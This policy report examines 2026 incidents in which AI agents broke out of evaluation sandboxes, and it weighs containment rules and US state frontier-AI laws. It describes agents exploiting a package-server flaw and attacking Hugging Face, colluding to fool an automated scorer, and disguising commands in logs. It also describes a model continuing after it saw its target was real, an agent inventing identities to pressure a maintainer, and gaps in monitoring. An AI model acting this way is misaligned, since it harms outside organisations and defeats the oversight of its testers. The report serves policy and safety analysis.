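# Mandatory containment and security rules for AI evaluations: how they could be written and enforced, and what developers object to

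## What evaluation containment is and why developers need it

Evaluation containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep an artificial intelligence (AI) model under test from affecting anything outside the test. It became a matter for legislators in 2026, when models from several developers reached outside organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In the best-known case, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The policy question is whether the law should require containment and in what form, or leave the choice to the organisations running the tests.

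### Capability evaluations and why the safeguards come off

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run these evaluations before they release a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Outside bodies, such as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), run them too.

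Success in such a test is much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. If the model breaks into a practice server, the testers know that it can, but they learn rather little if it fails, because a better prompt, more time or a tool it lacked might have changed the outcome. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls demonstrated capabilities a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers who want to get close to the upper limit therefore remove whatever might hold the model back.

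Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block, for instance, the writing of malware. With these safeguards in place, a poor score may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that a safeguard stopped it. OpenAI (2026) did not use its usual classifiers in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, because it wanted to estimate the models' maximal capabilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason for the company's testing without safeguards, and adds that such testing is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

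Developers remove more safeguards for some tests than for others. In the runs Anthropic examined in that post, the models had no classifiers but kept their safety training. The company sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which also lack safety training. OpenAI describes its models in the July tests as having "reduced cyber refusals". A legislator who writes "without safeguards" into a bill would have to specify which of these configurations it covers.

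The riskiest version of a model therefore exists inside the company, before any release. The version under test has fewer filters than the public one, or none, and its abilities are still unknown. Some of these models are never released. The one that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a law whose duties begin at release would not cover it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

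### A practice server and a missing package

To find out whether a new model can break into a server, a developer's engineers build a practice server, hide a short secret text on it and instruct the model to retrieve the text. Security professionals call this a capture-the-flag exercise. The model works as an agent, which means it takes actions with software tools over many steps. It issues a command, reads the result, writes a small program and tries again. A more elaborate version uses a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building its own ranges because public capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real intruder would face.

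The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model can act without reaching other systems. The model itself usually runs outside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes an arrangement in which a control program outside the sandbox receives each command from the model and sends it in for execution. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling, host and network. Tooling isolation determines whether the agent may run any program or only a few. Host isolation keeps the agent from breaking out of its virtual machine into the physical computer. Network isolation determines which other machines the sandbox can contact.

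Now the agent needs a scanning program that nobody has installed. Programmers normally download such ready-made software, called packages, from public registries on the internet. The engineers could give the sandbox an open internet connection, or they could let it connect only to an intermediary, a server inside the company that fetches packages from the registries and passes them on. OpenAI had chosen the intermediary.

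With either solution, the sandbox has egress, a route by which data or commands can leave it. An intermediary is meant to carry only packages, but it is software, and software has flaws. An agent that finds a zero-day in the intermediary, meaning a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed, may be able to send other traffic through it. OpenAI's models left their sandbox this way.

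The example also shows why hacking tests are harder to contain than most. They measure the same skill an agent would use to defeat the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Over that many runs, even a weakness that an agent finds only once in a thousand attempts will probably turn up.

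Two further measures deal with what the sandbox fails to stop. Logging records the agent's commands, network traffic and written reasoning. In monitoring, a person or program examines this activity, and the timing matters. Anthropic found its incidents in July 2026 by reviewing stored transcripts, and the earliest dated from April. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident that same July in which its security team noticed unusual traffic through general monitoring after the fact. According to the report, monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Anthropic has since introduced a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

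### Why a test often needs a connection

The simplest form of containment is an air gap, which means having no connection at all. In October 2026, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for air gaps as the initial default for models with hacking ability, in an open letter with 499 signatories, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

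Testers have had reasons to allow connections out of the sandbox. Engineers can install in advance only the software they think of, and AISI notes in its account of the toolkit that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need. If an agent fails because a common program is missing, testers learn little about its ability. Internet access also makes tests more realistic, because human attackers have it. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had given agents access to mirror an attacker's tools, and OpenAI, one of whose models took part in those tests, describes the purpose similarly. Finally, where the agent's software runs inside the sandbox and the model runs elsewhere, the two must communicate. Anthropic's default for outside testers permits only this connection.

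These reasons support some connection for some tests, but they do little to justify access to the open internet. Anthropic reports that most of its cyber evaluations are meant to have no internet connection. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations when the July incident occurred. It now requires a justification for internet access, and by 1 October it had resumed most of its testing under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further for the training of frontier models, which uses similar sandboxes, and calls having no live internet access the responsible approach.

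Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what the risks are if this is the only way to configure such tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). The practice of AISI and Anthropic suggests that it seldom is. But tighter configurations reduce accuracy. An agent that cannot fetch its tools may score below its real ability, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

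### What a rule might protect

A rule about test environments could aim to protect outsiders from the model being tested, protect the model from theft, or prevent cheating on the test. The same sandbox may serve all three aims, which makes them easy to confuse.

Thieves would want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats this problem separately from that of models causing harm on their own, and the company's experience in 2026 suggests that the separation is sound. By Anthropic's own assessment, its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because they took place in an evaluation partner's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Protecting the weights better would not have helped the organisations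 that the models attacked. Some measures address both problems. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, which hinders both a thief copying weights out and an agent trying to reach someone else's server.

Cheating is a measurement problem. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a good score by unintended means, such as looking up the answers. According to InfoCom, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around its sandbox restrictions and copied evaluation answers from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Copying a published answer makes the score worthless, though it may not damage anyone's systems. The Hugging Face case involved both cheating and a security breach, since the agents broke in to look for test solutions.

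From here on, "evaluation containment" means protecting outsiders. This report covers theft and cheating only where a containment measure also affects them.

A legislator who wants to protect outsiders can write the requirement in three forms. A prescriptive rule specifies the measures, such as a sandbox with no internet connection. A performance-based rule specifies the result, such as preventing any command from the agent from reaching a system outside the test, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the company to analyse its risks, write a plan and follow it.

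### The economic reason for regulating

Containment takes time. Someone has to work out which packages the agent will need, check every route out of the sandbox and watch the runs. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its stricter infrastructure controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in November that its new safety requirements, which go well beyond containment, slow its releases. A developer that contains its tests loosely gets the full benefit of the time saved. If an agent gets out, however, part of the damage falls on others, such as the company whose database it opens or the volunteer who has to examine its malicious code. Economists call such harm to people who had no say in the decision an externality. The standard prediction is that a company will take too little care when it does not bear the consequences.

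Lawsuits can correct this in principle by making the careless party pay, but the injured party has to know what happened in order to sue. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had detected the activity. They might never have learned of it if Anthropic had not gone through its own transcripts.

The argument has limits, because developers bear some of the damage themselves. OpenAI reports that its agents also attacked its own research infrastructure, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists a delay to its frontier training runs among the consequences. Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations. Both companies tightened their controls within weeks, so they had some incentive to do so, but it took effect only after outsiders had been harmed.

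Commercial pressure is not the whole explanation either. AISI does not sell models or compete with developers, but it also ran a hacking test with open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A duty to reassess containment before each new model might have prevented this, but it is not obvious that making careless developers pay would have done so.

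Competition still strengthens the case for a common rule. A developer that accepts delay on its own gives an advantage to rivals that do not, and Anthropic itself writes of the need to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" across the field. A legal requirement would impose the delay on every developer it covers.

Outsiders also benefit from the tests, because developers learn from the results which safeguards a model needs before millions of people can use it. If a containment rule were so burdensome that developers tested less, outsiders would face fewer accidents during testing but more dangerous models after release.

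## How containment failed in 2026

Between April and September 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into, or tried to break into, computer systems that were not part of the tasks their testers had given them. For someone drafting a rule, the most useful distinction between these cases is what separated the model from the outside world. OpenAI had built a barrier, but its agents found flaws in it. In tests that the security firm Irregular ran for several developers, the developers believed the internet connection was closed, but it was open. AISI had deliberately opened an internet connection for its tests.

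### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. Each agent ran in its own sandbox and fetched packages through OpenAI's internal package server. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the server did not separate its users' activity, so agents could leave messages there for one another. Flaws in the server's software also gave them a route to the internet.

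The warning signs went back two months. OpenAI dates the first successful use of this route to 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed message-board activity and internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff told them they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy use put the server out of action, and the next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it had identified and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July.

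METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined in.

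OpenAI says the agents broke in to look for solutions to the exercises. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Both accounts trace the behaviour to tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The design of a test therefore affects how hard an agent tries to escape the sandbox.

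Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. They also used a stranger's account at a storage service to store files, and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud company Modal's platform. Modal confirmed that the platform itself was not compromised.

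Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure started the investigation that led back to the agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably involved, and went public on 21 July. OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet and eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face.

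### The tests run with Irregular

Irregular builds simulated company networks and runs hacking tests in them for frontier developers, often with a turnaround of two or three days. Models from four developers attacked real organisations during its tests. In the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, the models could get online without defeating any barrier.

Anthropic found its cases in a review it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Six of the 141,006 runs it examined had ended in unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In all six, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model took credentials from the real company and opened a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model published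 a malicious package on a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application.

The April intrusions went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July.

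The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning and continued. Mythos 5 considered early on that the targets might be real, but then concluded that they were not. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but they show that testers could not rely on the model to stop at the boundary.

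A fourth Anthropic case followed in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). The company later gave more detail in its stock-market listing documents. According to a Greek news report on those documents, Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, the incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active operation. In one of them, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator rights on an outside system, changed its settings and reached one person's private information.

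On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a very similar incident, in which an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August. Meta announced a day later that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Google confirmed on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The model had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

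Some of the four developers' announcements stem from the same failure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published before Google's confirmation, attributes the disclosures by Irregular's other customers to the same underlying issue that Anthropic had made public, in a single test scenario. Irregular had checked the fictional company's name against real ones but missed an obscure domain. Models from several developers then attacked the same poorly protected website. It is unclear whether Google's cases have the same cause.

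The word "misconfiguration", which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all use, may not be accurate. An anonymous source familiar with the matter said in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the sandbox had internet access to make the test realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for such tests. Anthropic also mentions a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. If the source is right, one side may have wanted the internet access, and the fault lay in how responsibility was divided between the developer and its evaluator.

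### AISI's open connection

AISI's incident happened in the last week of July, while it was comparing two cyber ranges. AISI ran seven models on the ranges, 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond what it had authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity rather than separate attacks.

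In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because a person was alert.

No agent broke out of its sandboxed virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems. The boundary that failed existed only in the instructions. OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, AISI had also set up the prompt incorrectly, so the task appeared to have no solution within the rules.

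The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August and published its findings the next day.

In October, after reviewing Mythos 5's behaviour, Anthropic said it had found the model very hard to divert once the attack had begun, even by telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers, the Associated Press reports. Testers may therefore need a way to cut off a misbehaving agent, because telling it to stop may not be enough.

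### Incidents outside hacking tests

On 20 September, an OpenAI model got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This happened during a training run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, not during an evaluation. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI says its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But according to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*, the company only discovered the breach afterwards. Both accounts can be true if the monitoring raised an alarm but could not block the connection.

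Some of the activity at OpenAI in May also came from training runs. An agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet exercise tried to get online through the package server, and agents in later runs asked one another for missing files. None of these agents was taking a hacking test, so a rule limited to hacking evaluations would not have covered these events or the one in September.

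On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The portal held aggregate health data, and the government said no personal information had been accessed. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. A day later OpenAI said its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites, but that it had found no evidence of a compromise.

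Outside researchers independently traced some of the activity. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI made a failed attempt on a US Department of Education website. It also reported failed attempts against Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, but could not confidently link these to OpenAI.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam and went no further, but it could have wasted an investigator's time. The incident involved no hacking, and a rule that covered only tests of dangerous capabilities would probably not have applied to this test.

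### What went wrong, by cause

| Cause | Cases | What happened | Would ordinary security practice have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a permitted connection or in the barrier itself | OpenAI's ExploitGym tests in July; OpenAI's training run of 20 September | Agents found a way through isolation that was in place | Partly |
| Misconfiguration | Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and possibly Google | Sandboxes that developers believed to be offline had internet access | Yes |
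| Deliberate live internet access | AISI's cyber-range test in July | Agents used an open connection against outsiders | Largely |
| Slow detection, in addition to another cause | OpenAI in July, Anthropic from April, AISI in July | Agents operated for between three days and about three months before anyone noticed | At OpenAI, probably; elsewhere less certain |

Misconfiguration is the easiest cause to remove. Before a test, an engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and call off the test if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic lists this check among those that could have prevented its incidents. It would also have made the coincidence of names harmless, because a model without an internet connection cannot attack a real company that shares the fictional one's name. A written agreement about who is responsible for isolation would address the misunderstanding between developer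 and evaluator, and Irregular now plans to document each test's setup with its customers.

When a test needs the internet, the usual precaution is to allow access only to the sites it requires. This would have blocked much of what AISI's agents did, such as sending files to strangers and using an anonymity network. It might not have blocked their most serious attempt, which was on GitHub, because GitHub is also an obvious place to download tools. If GitHub had been permitted, the restrictions would have had to let agents read from it but not post to it.

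The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. Engineers cannot fix a zero-day in advance, and after OpenAI closed the first set of flaws, its agents found others. But by 5 July the company knew that the server had come under hostile administrator control, and it had linked earlier suspicious activity to the same benchmark. Many security teams would have kept such tests offline until they understood what had happened, but OpenAI restarted them within two days. Its report recommends several overlapping but independent controls, so that a single flaw is not enough for an agent to escape. Security engineers have long recommended this approach, called defence in depth.

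Detection was slow for different reasons in different places. At OpenAI, the tools raised alarms, but people did not act on them firmly enough. The company admits that by early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' message board. That was a failure of procedure, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, presents it as one.

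Irregular says hacking tests are hard to monitor. Standard monitoring software looks for signs of an attack, but the agent in these tests is supposed to attack something, so the logs are full of such signs. The software has to distinguish attacks on the practice server from attacks on other people's servers, which Irregular says current tools do poorly. The incidents were also rare and usually came after hundreds of steps. But a monitor that checks only which addresses an agent contacts would not need to judge whether its commands look hostile.

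OpenAI claims that better monitoring would have changed the outcome. It tested its newer monitoring system on a simulation of the July incident and found that the system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran this test itself, already knowing what the system had to find. The alert of 27 June also suggests that early warning is of limited use unless someone is required to stop the run.

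### A preventable lapse or a new kind of risk

The Associated Press reports in general terms that industry critics blame many of the incidents on security lapses at the companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this view in the best-known case, reporting that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Some of the companies involved say much the same about their own cases. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. It adds that the website in its scenario was so badly protected that most frontier models could break into it, so the incident reveals little about any particular model.

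Anthropic calls its three July cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. The models followed their instructions in an environment that Anthropic had described to them incorrectly. This explanation is convenient for Anthropic, because a faulty test environment reflects less badly on the models it sells than a faulty model does. It is plausible for the runs in which the model mistook real systems for part of the exercise, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

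People who see a new kind of risk point mainly to how the agents at OpenAI and AISI behaved. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It describes the breach as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It also found in its records that the model mainly responsible had increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure during a training run. Training had rewarded the model when such probing produced the right answer. METR found that some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

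Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, goes further in a personal essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. AISI is more cautious about what its agents understood, but says it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

Neither side needs to assume that the models were malicious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Even if he is right about its motives, Hugging Face still had an intruder in its production systems.

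The two readings are less opposed than they look. The mistake at Irregular was an old one, but it caused damage because of what the models could do with it. A sandbox accidentally left online is fairly harmless if the program inside cannot break into other systems. If it can, the same accident lets it break into an unrelated company's systems. Irregular acknowledges this, saying that existing safeguards may no longer suffice as models become stronger.

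The disagreement is about how long ordinary precautions will work. If the incidents were mostly lapses, legislators could prevent many similar ones by making existing good practice compulsory. If agents keep finding flaws that their developers don't know about, a fixed list of precautions will go out of date, and the rule will also have to require fresh tests of the barrier and a reliable way to stop a run. The evidence from 2026 supports the first explanation for Irregular's cases and gives some support to the second for OpenAI's, where agents defeated a barrier days after engineers had repaired it.

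### Gaps in the evidence

Most of what is known comes from the organisations that ran the tests. METR's investigation is the main exception, but it had limits. OpenAI set the period METR could examine, which excluded the training runs in May and the company's response, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

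The records themselves may not be fully reliable. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made some commands look like different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but outsiders cannot check.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

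No one outside the companies knows how many tests passed without incident. Irregular puts the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic had six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and AISI had ten in 122, or about one in twelve. These figures are not comparable, because the tasks differed and AISI had left the connection open for every run, but they suggest that the rate depends heavily on how testers set up the environment. The accounts described here give no public figure of this kind for Google or Meta.

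After Anthropic's first announcement, the law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More have followed, though several of them stem from a single Irregular scenario. The way the incidents came to light suggests that others may be unreported. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had made an announcement. Google confirmed its case four months after the event, when a newspaper asked about it, and Australians learned of theirs from their prime minister. Disclosure was largely voluntary, apart from any existing legal reporting duties. A developer that has reported no incident may have contained its tests well or may not have checked its logs.

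## What existing law already requires

When the incidents of 2026 happened, California had the only American law in force aimed specifically at frontier developers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. All three laws require a company to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but they let the company decide how to isolate a model under test. The European Union's rules cover more kinds of harm, but they mainly concern models that a company puts on the market. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computer also faces the same computer-crime and negligence law as anyone else.

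### The state laws and the company's own plan

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law and a milder version of a bill the governor had vetoed the year before. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) places most duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

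Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten topics. Three of them come near containment:

- the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer;
- the review of risk assessments and safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it extensively internally;
- the management of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

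The first topic concerns theft and sabotage, not harm to outsiders. The other two are closer to the problem, but they depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face intrusion fits both of these descriptions fairly well, but the damage was far below the threshold. A company can therefore write a complete framework without explaining how it keeps a hacking test from reaching other people's servers.

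SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding by allowing a civil penalty if the developer fails to follow it. A developer that promised to run all hacking tests offline would therefore break California law by running one online. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to limit what the developer promises. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 is thus a weak form of management-based rule, because it requires a plan but sets no minimum for what the plan must achieve.

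SB 53's design responds to an evidence dilemma, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. Rules made too early may entrench the wrong practices, but rules made too late leave society exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose information that can inform later policy. In 2025 legislators had no record of agents escaping from tests, so it would have been hard to write a sensible containment standard. They now have such a record, although most of it came from voluntary announcements. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

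New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats the ten topics almost word for word. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each of them, which may make a vague framework harder to defend. The more important difference is that New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to adopt rules implementing the act and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules. The New York office could probably use its power to make a developer describe the test environment from which a model escaped. A regulation prescribing how to build that environment would have a weaker legal basis, because the act contains no such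 duty to implement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need a framework until a year later. From then on, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The duty to report incidents appears to start in 2027, because the act applies the later date only to the framework and the audits, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying it starts in 2028.

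| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Security | Framework describes how the company protects unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | As in California |
| Internal use | Framework topic, plus summaries of risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | Much as in New York |
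| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the company has facts to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Standard for test environments | None | None | None |

Regulators may not learn about dangerous tests from the summaries of internal-use assessments. The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but none of the three acts defines internal use or sets a minimum for the assessment. It is unclear whether running a model through a hacking benchmark counts as internal use. Even if it does, a summary could leave out the sandbox.

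All three laws require a transparency report when a company deploys a new model, but giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers, so outside evaluators have no duties under either law. When Anthropic, OpenAI and others sent models to Irregular, which ran the environment in which isolation failed, Irregular had no duties under SB 53.

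### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the legal research organisation LawAI within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the Hugging Face breach met that definition. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the answer would be the same under the other two states' laws.

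The definition has four categories. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, to which the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. None of these three applies to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

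The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if this causes no injury or financial loss. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. All of these elements must be present, and Arnold and Llerena find each of them uncertain.

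**Deception.** The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena note that public reports did not yet show which was true, and that deception is especially hard to prove if it depends on an agent's intentions. METR found in August that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and sometimes disguised their commands, which makes deception easier to prove. In its defence, OpenAI would probably cite its statement that the attempts it observed did not affect its monitoring logs.

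OpenAI could try to rely on the evaluation exception because the breach happened during an evaluation. But ExploitGym was designed to measure whether agents could exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so they consider this element arguably met.

**Increased catastrophic risk.** They think this is the hardest element to satisfy. An agent that can hack on its own could do more damage than one that cannot, but most improvements in AI models also increase the damage they could do. An intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the statute is meant to address. A regulator could reply that the law requires only a demonstration of increased risk, and that several hundred agents joining an unauthorised attack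 is such a demonstration. The wording does not settle who would be right.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the definition depends on whether an incident involved deception or what it implies about future risk, which a developer often cannot tell until someone has investigated. Incident reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would rather require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in high-risk fields such as hacking, or that reveal safety and security failures. Because a report under these laws takes little effort to file, they see little reason to define reportable incidents so narrowly.

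The fourth category fits the other incidents of 2026 even less well. In the runs at Irregular that Anthropic has described, the models used an open connection and followed instructions that misdescribed their environment, so there was little deception of the developer. In AISI's test, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, but the statute counts only deception against the developer, not against outsiders. The law is meant to reveal loss of control, yet it would probably have missed most of the cases in which outsiders' systems were attacked.

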